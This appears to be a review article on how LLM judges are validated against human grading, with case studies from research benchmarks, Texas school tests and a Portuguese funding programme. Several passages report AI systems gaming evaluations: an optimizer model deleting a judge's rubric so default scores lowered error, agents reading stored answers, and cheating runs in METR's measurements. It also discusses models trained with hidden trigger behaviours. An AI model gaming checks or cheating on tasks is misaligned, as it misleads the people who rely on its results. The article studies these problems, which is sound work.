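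The researchers tested eight commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by agreement with single labels performed up to 30% worse than those selected with the fuller answers. On toxicity, Mistral Small ranked first by the fuller answers but seventh of eight by single labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by single labels, but its consistency with human decisions was 30% worse than Mistral Small's.

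The toxicity result depends on an assumption about how many raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers had to assume this share because the dataset contained only one label from each rater per comment. In an analysis of five judges, they varied the share and measured how often each judge's decision to allow or remove a comment matched people's.

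| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude is the better judge if the share is 20% or less, and Mistral is if it is 30% or more. This is good evidence that single labels can hide which judge is better, but identifying the better one requires asking raters the fuller question.

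In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced choices harmed judge selection most when people and judges tended to resolve unclear cases in opposite directions. Random mistakes by raters mattered less because they affected the comparison with every judge. With a complete set of options, one rating per item worked as well for selecting judges as three ratings per item did with incomplete options.

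### Agreement with a poorly defined standard

Chehbouni and colleagues apply concepts from the social sciences, where researchers often measure abstract qualities such as political attitudes. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates with another measure of the same quality. Early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on evidence of convergent validity, with human ratings as the other measure. But the correlation supports the judge only if the human ratings are themselves valid, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that they often are not.

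Howcroft and colleagues reviewed twenty years of human evaluation of generated text and found that researchers defined the same criteria in different ways, or not at all, and often gave annotators vague instructions. Two annotators may then rate different qualities under the same name.

Chehbouni and colleagues illustrate the problem with SummEval, a set of news summaries that researchers often use to test judges. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Their instructions defined it as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Three later papers gave LLM judges different tasks:

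- One used its own definition, which included word choice and punctuation, and a scale from 1 to 3.
- Another repeated the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. It used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100.
- A third gave no definition and asked the judge either to choose the more fluent of two summaries or to score them from 1 to 10.

A judge can correlate highly with people's fluency ratings in such a test even if it does not measure fluency. Good summaries are often good in several ways, so a judge that rates overall quality will also tend to agree with people about fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence from Hu and colleagues that LLMs often confuse fluency with other qualities, such as relevance. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the judge's fluency scores with people's ratings of other qualities. If the scores correlate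 at 0.60 with people's fluency ratings but at 0.65 with their relevance ratings, the judge is probably not measuring fluency alone.

Convergent validity is only one of the seven kinds of validity that Chehbouni and colleagues use. Others concern whether a measure covers every relevant aspect of a quality, whether it predicts related events, and what happens when people act on its results. For instance, a judge that checks only for insults would miss other forms of toxicity, however well it agreed with people about insults.

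The argument is weaker when the goal is to measure human opinion. If a developer wants to know which of two greetings users prefer, the users' choices are the answer. The developer still has to ask a representative group of users, but doesn't need to check whether their preferences are correct.

### A reference standard made by a model

One recent study was partly circular. Wahi used an LLM judge to rate code quality in 54 directories from 1 to 5, and a second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores.

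Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the directories, resolving their disagreements by consensus. Wahi's team tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then used it to score the other 39. So for 72% of the directories, the test measured how closely one model agreed with another.

The 0.3-point figure comes from the same 15 directories that the team used for tuning, so it does not show how accurate the 39 model-made scores are. The error on new directories is probably larger. If the judge and the scoring model are related, they may also make similar mistakes, which the comparison would count as correct ratings.

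In an early prototype, the second model improved the judge's measured accuracy by deleting its grading rubric. The judge then wrote comments without scores, and the evaluation software filled in a 3 for every rating. These 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's earlier ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the software selected the broken judge.

Wahi admits that using an LLM to produce the reference scores is the arrangement the paper argues against, and says the alternative was to have no benchmark. But the team could also have treated the strong model's scores as machine scores and corrected them with human scores from randomly chosen directories not used for tuning. This would have required more human work, since 15 directories are too few for both tuning and correction.

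### Standards other than human labels

Executable checks and formal proofs do not depend on whether an answer impresses anyone, but someone still has to decide which result is right, and that decision can be wrong. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified, for example, rejected correct solutions. Similarly, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that formal verification works only if people understand the tool and give it a well-specified problem. If the problem is specified incorrectly, a proof checker can confirm a proof of the wrong theorem.

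Planted errors can reveal mistakes that human graders and the judge share. An evaluator who inserts a false statement into a correct answer knows, without asking a grader, that the answer should now fail. If the judge and the human graders both pass it, they have made the same mistake.

The result depends heavily on which errors the evaluator plants. Beck and colleagues' participants corrected 82% of misspelled or invented numbers but only 31% of those that did not fit a definition. A test with four times as many of the easier errors as the harder ones would give a detection rate of 72%, and a test with the reverse proportions would give 41%. Either figure would describe performance on real errors only if the mix was realistic, and evaluators cannot plant kinds of errors they have not thought of.

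Wahi also plants cases that a system can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score shows that it cheated. In one of Wahi's systems, agents scored 100% by reading stored answers, but their true pass rate was 68%.

Later events can also test a judge. A developer can see whether approved code causes faults after release, or whether a forecast comes true. This takes time, and by then the developer may have replaced both the model and the judge. It can bring back verification bias. If the developer releases only code the judge approved, no one learns whether the rejected code would have worked. Some outcomes also reflect human opinion. Users may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so a high return rate does not show that its answers are good.

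Panels of experts can correct mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge. They help less with vague criteria, because experts often disagree about those too, as they did about empathic communication. Discussion can help a panel notice an error, but it can also lead everyone to accept the most confident member's view. If members record their verdicts before the discussion, the evaluator can see how much they agreed independently.

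Consistency tests require no labels. A researcher can check whether a judge gives the same answer the same score each time and whether it prefers the same answer when the order changes. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A, at least one of its three verdicts is wrong, whatever the correct ranking is. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that LLM judges were inconsistent with themselves across different text-generation tasks.

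Passing these checks is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. Tiwari had two small models each score 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, then compared their scores with the average score from nine people.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that got the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
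| Average error, ignoring direction | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average error upward | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Disagreement among the annotators cannot explain these results, because the average correlation between two of them was 0.967. The judges are old and small, and the answers came from a much weaker model, so the figures are a poor guide to current judges. But the problem does not depend on the model. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would pass every consistency test described here, so these tests can rule out a judge but not validate one.

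### Outputs that people can no longer grade

Human labels become unavailable when outputs are too difficult for people to assess, which Marro and colleagues call the post-comprehension regime. It arises when people lose the ability to do any one of four things reliably: write questions that challenge leading models, verify the reference answers, grade complete solutions, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one.

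Marro and colleagues propose that people check specific claims of error instead of whole answers. A mathematician may be unable to verify a 50-page proof but able to confirm that a counterexample disproves one of its steps. Under their standard, which they call critique-resilient correctness, an answer counts as correct if no critic produces a claim of error that survives checking within a fixed amount of effort.

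Their procedure works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and answers it. Every other model can criticize both, and a single successful criticism removes the question.
2. A second model tries to answer the question. If it gives up, the question's author wins.
3. The author accepts the second model's answer or points to a specific fault, with evidence. A fault can be an error or a gap that makes the answer too hard to check.
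4. The two models may debate the claim. A panel of models that took no part in the round then votes on it. A unanimous vote stands, and people decide the other cases.
5. A statistical model uses the results to rate how well each model answers questions and how well it writes them and finds errors.

In the last step, the probability that a model answers a question successfully is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(answering strength − question difficulty)).

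A model whose strength equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose strength is 1 higher succeeds about 73% of the time. The method estimates difficulty from which models succeed, so no one has to label it in advance.

Marro and colleagues tested the procedure on mathematics with eight LLMs. The scores were stable when the researchers resampled the data, and they correlated with scores on human-designed benchmarks. The rankings also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators.

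The correlation with existing benchmarks is encouraging, but it was measured on material that people could still grade, so it cannot show that the method works when people can no longer grade the material.

A confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer with no confirmed error may still contain one that the critics missed. In the third step, only the model that wrote the question criticizes the second model's answer, so if it overlooks an error, the answer counts as a success. People also never see the claims on which the panel votes unanimously. As in other hybrid pipelines, a random audit of those votes could help reveal errors that the panel members share.

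The method suits mathematics and programming, where a counterexample or a failed test can settle a dispute. Subjective judgments, such as whether a reply was kind, often lack this kind of evidence, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge.

### Independent checks with different errors

Other fields also measure things without a perfect standard, which is the best reply to the charge of circularity. A biopsy can miss a tumour, yet doctors still learn from comparing scans with biopsies. They can trust a result more when several methods that go wrong for different reasons agree on it.

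If the errors are independent, the agreement rates alone can reveal how accurate each method is. Suppose three graders give pass-or-fail verdicts, each is right more than half the time, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2 × first grader's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second grader's accuracy − 1).

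Three pairs of graders give three equations, which are enough to find the three accuracies. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 74% of cases and with an automated check on 78%, while people agree with the automated check on 71%. Solving the equations gives an accuracy of 90% for the judge, 80% for people and 85% for the automated check. The calculation does not treat any of the three as the correct standard.

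The method fails if the judge and people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases. If errors were independent, people would make the same mistake in 2 of those 10. If they make the same mistake in 8 instead, both accuracies stay the same, but the agreement rate rises from 74% to 86% and the equations give the wrong answers.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if the judge and people share errors |
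|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| People | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| Automated check | 85% | 85% | 79% |

The judge now looks almost perfect, and the automated check looks like the least accurate of the three, although it is actually more accurate than the people.

The reply is therefore strongest for tasks such as programming, where evaluators can compare a judge with tests, expert reviews and faults reported after release. Each of these checks can fail, but often for different reasons. The reply is weaker for tone or empathy, where almost every check depends on human opinion. Adding more LLM judges does not solve this, because different models often make the same mistakes.

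Independent checks also need a shared definition of the quality they measure. If an expert takes "toxic" to mean insulting and an automated check looks for threats, both may be accurate by their own definitions and still disagree. That disagreement would count as error in the equations.

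## How have machine and human grading been divided in practice?

People grade a fixed share of the answers in some school tests and the doubtful claims in a public funding programme. In AI research that relies on an LLM judge, they often grade nothing. Where researchers have compared a judge's labels with people's, correcting the judge's labels has sometimes changed which method scored best.

### School and admission tests

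The Texas Education Agency uses an automated engine to score every written answer in STAAR, the state's school tests, then sends at least 25% of the answers to people. According to the Texas Tribune (2024), the engine was trained on 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring. The agency distinguishes the engine, which was built for scoring, from chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Some answers go to people because the engine has low confidence in its score. The agency told the Hays Free Press that this confidence is the engine's estimate of how likely a person is to give the same score. Others go because the engine attaches a "condition code" to them. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from a regional education centre, lists the kinds of answers that receive a code, including those that are blank, too short, mostly copied, off-topic or in another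 language, and those with ideas the engine does not recognize.

The guide also explains that these answers count towards the 25%, so the human-scored quarter is not a random sample. If the engine flagged 15% of all answers, for example, only another 10% of all answers, or about 12% of the unflagged ones, would have to go to people to reach the minimum.

The Texas Education Agency evaluated the engine on a random sample in spring 2024, which avoids the verification bias of checking only flagged cases. The agency reports that every question met all its performance criteria on this sample. The engine performed poorly on low-confidence answers, which the agency takes as a sign that the threshold identifies answers that are hard to score. The engine and human raters agreed very closely on answers coded for unfamiliar vocabulary. The engine performed adequately on answers with two other codes,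 which the agency planned to refine.

These results support the design, but they come from the agency that runs the tests. Good performance on a random sample also doesn't show that the engine is equally accurate for every group of students. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, warned that the engine could reproduce biases in its training data and reward formulaic writing. The union also complained that the agency had not yet released a promised technical report.

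With the change, the agency expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from the roughly 6,000 it hired in 2023. According to the San Antonio Report, a redesign had given the tests seven times as many written questions, and the agency expected full human scoring to cost $15–20 million. State representative Gina Hinojosa objected to the change in a letter to the education commissioner. An agency spokesperson replied that a committee had heard about the plan in August 2022, according to The Dallas Express.

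School districts have also checked scores themselves. District leaders in the San Antonio area planned to review tests that had received a zero. Such a review can find answers that the engine scored too harshly, but not ones it scored too generously, because no score is lower than zero.

Formal rescoring has a similar limitation. A district can request a new score but pays a fee unless the score changes. Districts have little reason to challenge a score that looks too high, so the share of challenged scores that change is a poor estimate of the engine's overall error rate. The random sample is much better for estimating that rate.

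ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, has used a program called e-rater to check human scores rather than replace them. A person and e-rater each score every essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by too much. Every essay therefore has at least one human reader, while up to three-quarters of the written answers in Texas have none. The ETS rule costs more and still misses some errors, because an essay never reaches a second reader if the first reader and e-rater give it similar wrong scores.

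### Funding claims in Portugal

A public funding programme in Portugal used a model to select details for human attention. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes about 80,000 claims for energy-saving home improvements. Each claim came with an average of eleven documents, and reviewers had a checklist of more than 80 items.

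GPT-4o extracted details from the documents, such as the buyer's name and the invoice amount. The system then compared these with what the applicant had entered. It marked matching items "No Verification Needed" and flagged mismatches for a manual check. About 10% of documents were in formats the system did not support, and it prompted reviewers to read those themselves.

In a test on 200 applications, an average of 76% of the checks needed no human intervention. These included checks where the system made a mistake that a reviewer would recognize at once, such as a misplaced digit, so 76% is not the system's accuracy. A separate analysis of about 7,000 fields from the same applications rated 88% of outputs as accurate. By the paper's definition, the share needing no intervention should be at least as high as the share that was accurate. The figures may conflict because one was averaged across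 sections of the form and the other across individual fields.

Marques and colleagues report that the system rarely overlooked a real discrepancy. To judge the arrangement, a reader would also need to know how many real discrepancies there were. If 100 of the 7,000 fields contained a real discrepancy and the system missed 35 of them, the misses would amount to only 0.5% of all fields but 35% of the discrepancies.

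Reviewer productivity rose by 20.1%, much less than one might expect from the 76%, because reviewers still had other work to do on each application. Some reviewers also lost confidence in the tool after seeing it make mistakes, even minor ones. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. The researchers read this as a sign that reviewers were making fewer mistakes, but the comparison has no control group. Appeals would also fall if reviewers approved more claims or if later claims were simpler.

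The same team built a tool that summarized companies' applications for help with expanding abroad. For 50 past applications that reviewers had summarized without AI, the model's summaries had an average similarity of 0.77 to the reviewers' summaries, out of a maximum of 1. For 11 later applications, where reviewers had the tool, the average was 0.99. Measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9.

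The near-identical wording suggests that the reviewers mostly kept the model's text. The later figure is therefore weak evidence of that text's quality, although Marques and colleagues present the change as a large gain in alignment. GPT-4's measured accuracy rose similarly when Schroeder and colleagues' annotators saw its labels. The result from unaided reviewers is more informative. On 764 past applications, they and the model agreed about 70% of the time on which of a company's activities were valid and how to classify them.

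### Benchmarks built with experts

OpenAI released three benchmarks in 2025 that give experts different jobs. In HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote the grading criteria and GPT-4.1 checked whether each response met them. In PaperBench, where AI agents try to replicate research papers, the papers' authors helped write detailed grading rubrics and a model applied them. In GDPval, a test of professional work, experts did the grading by comparing a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

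On HealthBench, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on a set of shared criteria. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 score of 0.71, which is the average of its F1 scores for criteria that a response met and those it did not. It did better than the average physician in five of seven themes. These results are good evidence that GPT-4.1 could take the place of an additional physician in most themes, but they don't show that the physicians' verdicts were right.

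PaperBench's judge, based on o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83 against human grading. Expert grading took tens of hours per paper, and the judge cost about $66 per paper. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 items, so some of the judge's errors may cancel out in a paper's overall score.

GDPval offers the most direct comparison. Its automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI made the grader available to other researchers but did not use it to replace the experts. The gap is only five points, but agreement rates don't show whether the grader's errors favour models or professionals.

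All three figures are for judges from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how well current models would grade the same work. A new judge would need its own comparison with experts.

### How often researchers check their judges

Most research papers on text generation that use an LLM judge do not report comparing it with human evaluation. Yang and colleagues examined 3,334 papers from 2020–2025 and found 679 that used an LLM judge. Of these, 433 also used human evaluation, but only 254 (37% of the 679) reported comparing the two.

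The abstract's figure of fewer than 8% is lower because it is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge to check. The higher figure is still low, and it has not improved as judges have become common. Only about 35% of the papers from 2025 that used a judge reported checking it.

Many researchers already had the data to check their judge against people. Of the 179 papers that used both without comparing them, 76% had the judge and the people grade on at least one of the same criteria. If those papers had reported a comparison, the share of judges checked would have risen from 37% to about 58% with little extra work.

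LLM judges do not seem to replace human evaluators within individual papers. After accounting for year, topic and conference, papers that used an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers that did not. The overall share of papers with human evaluation still fell from 51% to 43%. Papers on translation and question answering were only about half as likely as others to include human evaluation.

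Yang and colleagues divided their own work between an LLM and people according to what each did well. The LLM decided whether each paper had compared its judge with people. Nine researchers repeated this task for 90 papers and agreed with the LLM on 88.9%, so the count of 254 is approximate. The LLM extracted far fewer results of these comparisons than people did, an average of 4.31 per paper compared with 13.86, mainly because the conversion from PDF to text had lost most of the tables. The team therefore used only human-extracted results, from 70 papers, to study how closely judges matched people.

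In those papers, judges matched people moderately well on overall quality. On fluency and coherence, the median correlation was about 0.4 or lower, and results varied widely between studies. A judge validated on overall quality may therefore be unsuitable for scoring fluency. Actual agreement could be lower than these figures if researchers are less likely to publish comparisons in which their judge did badly.

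### Correcting a judge's verdicts

Some researchers check a large number of verdicts and correct the wrong ones before calculating their results. In *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027), GPT-5.4 judged whether an AI assistant's answers supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. Five authors checked 5,160 verdicts, agreed with 94.2% and corrected the other 301.

In 265 of the 301 errors (88%), the judge said that a neutral answer took a side. Many of these answers were hedged or only reported someone else's opinion. The judge made the opposite mistake in only 11 cases, and it confused support with opposition in the other 25.

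All the errors occurred in two tasks, which accounted for 4,200 of the verdicts. Within these, the judge overstated the share of answers that took a side by about six percentage points. The 94.2% agreement rate would not have revealed this. Agreement ranged from 98.5% on product recommendations to 89.9% on questions about celebrities. The other 960 verdicts, on summaries and email drafts, needed no correction.

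Correcting individual verdicts fixes the result without a statistical model, but people have to read every case that counts towards that result. The corrections are also only as accurate as the reviewers, and if the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts first, anchoring could have made the count of 301 too low.

### Checking the final labels

A result often depends on several verdicts in a row, so small errors can add up. If a label is right only when two verdicts are both right, and each is independently right 90% of the time, the label is right 81% of the time. An evaluator who checks the two steps separately may not notice this lower accuracy.

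In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) validated the final labels used to calculate their results. They studied models that researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as replying in French when a certain string of characters appears. They compared an older method with their new one, which gets such a model to describe its own hidden behaviour.

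LLM judges graded the descriptions in stages. One judge checked whether a description matched the true behaviour. If it did not, another sorted it into a category, such as a made-up behaviour or a remark that any chatbot might make. For some of the models, a further judge classified correct descriptions as either general ("I give false answers") or only repeating details from the training data.

Four people (the first author and three volunteers) and two AI models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) checked samples of the results without knowing the judge's verdict or which method had produced each description. The samples contained 173, 97 and 69 descriptions for the three judging tasks. They included cases from every kind of verdict, whereas OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model often failed.

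The judges agreed only modestly with the raters' majority. Kappa was 0.53 on whether a description matched the true behaviour, 0.38 on whether a mismatch was made up, and 0.15 on whether a correct description was general. On the first task, the judge accepted about 25% more descriptions than the human majority. The first author and the two AI raters agreed more closely with one another than any of them did with the judge, which suggests that the disagreement came from consistent faults in the judge and not simply from a vague task.

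The errors also carried over from one stage to the next. The last judge received only descriptions that the first judge had accepted as correct, but the raters judged that 23% of these did not report the behaviour at all. Even if the last judge had sorted them perfectly, its counts would have included descriptions that belonged in neither group.

Kutsyk and Zieliński used the raters' verdicts to correct the published rates. For the first task, the calculation is

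corrected rate = share the judge accepts × raters' acceptance rate among those + share the judge rejects × raters' acceptance rate among those.

The human majority accepted 64% of the sampled descriptions that the judge had accepted and 13% of those it had rejected. If the judge accepted half of a method's descriptions and the same rates applied, the corrected acceptance rate would be 0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 13% = 38.5%. Reviewing only the accepted cases would give 32%, because the second term requires human labels for rejected cases.

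The correction weakened the paper's main claim about made-up behaviours. These are the shares of all descriptions that reported one:

| Whose labels | Older method | New method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 59% | 29% | 2.03 |
| Three volunteers | 51% | 40% | 1.27 |
| Two AI raters | 60% | 37% | 1.62 |
| All six raters | 59% | 35% | 1.67 |

The new method did better in every row, so the direction of the result is well supported, but its size is less certain. The paper says the new method "roughly halves" the rate, but the reduction estimated from the raters' labels is between 22% and 41%. These estimates are only partly corrected, because the calculation keeps the first judge's decisions about which descriptions were wrong.

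Other results changed more. For a model trained to give false answers, the judge counted 420 of 500 descriptions from the new method as correct and general, but the estimate based on the raters' labels was about 110 to 150. For a model trained to name former German cities, the judge counted 37 general descriptions from the older method and 13 from the new one. The corrected estimates were about 4 and 11, which put the new method ahead.

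Some of the corrected figures rest on very few cases. The reversal depends on 25 sampled descriptions from the older method and 13 from the new one, and the volunteers' majority covered only 9 descriptions in that task. One of the human raters was an author of the paper. The study is therefore better evidence that its judges were unreliable than of the exact corrected values. It also shows why evaluators should check the labels that enter the final calculation, even if each judge seems acceptable on its own.

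### When a scoring rule decides the result

People may agree about what happened in a case and still disagree about how to count it. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated.

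Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 20 involve cheating. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the evaluator leaves out the cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon can change far more, because it comes from a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. If the curve is nearly flat around 50%, a small change in the success rates can move the estimated time horizon by many hours.

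Which rule is right depends on what the evaluator wants to measure, so more human review would not settle it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model works honestly has good reason to count cheating as failure, but the cheating runs can't show what the model could have done without cheating. Publishing the result under each rule lets readers see how much the choice matters.

Unless cheating counts as success, the result also depends on how well the evaluator detects cheating. An undetected cheat is scored as an honest success, which makes the estimate too high. A random audit of apparently honest successes would help show how common undetected cheating is.

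### Reporting standards

Readers can judge how grading was divided between humans and machines only if evaluators describe it. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge, grouped on five cards that cover the context, the grading criteria, the development of the judge, the final pipeline and the evaluation of the judge.

Several questions on the cards would reveal problems that a single agreement rate hides. The evaluator states whether the test set included hard cases, which models and prompts they tried, and whether they reported the results of those trials. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a score is high partly because the evaluator tried 20 prompts and picked the one that happened to score best. The evaluator also states whether the criteria changed after they had adjusted the judge, which would help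 readers detect criteria drift. The cards also include the model's version and date of use, how the evaluator calculated the final score, and what harm a wrong result could cause.

The cards are less specific about hybrid pipelines. One of the 45 questions is whether the set-up uses a single judge, a jury of judges, a human in the loop or something else. The answer would be the same whether people review 2% of cases or half of them. None of the questions, as listed, covers what share of the verdicts came from people or how the evaluator chose cases for human review.

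Yang and colleagues offer a shorter checklist. They advise researchers to check a judge separately on each criterion, using existing human labels if a set covers that criterion and labelling their own sample if not. They also recommend keeping experts as the main source of evidence on sensitive criteria and on those where judges agree poorly with people. Following the checklist would prevent researchers from citing good agreement on overall quality to justify a judge's scores for fluency, but like the cards, it doesn't cover how cases are selected for review.

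A report on a hybrid pipeline needs only a few more details: the number of cases graded at each stage, the rule that flagged them, the size and results of any random sample from the unflagged cases, and whether reviewers could see the judge's verdict. For the running example, a short version could read, "The judge graded 10,000 responses. Without seeing its verdicts, people graded all 600 flagged responses and 150 chosen at random from the rest. They found 300 failures among the flagged responses and 3 in the random sample." From this, a reader can calculate the estimated failure rate of 4.9% and see that much of it depends on the three failures in the sample.
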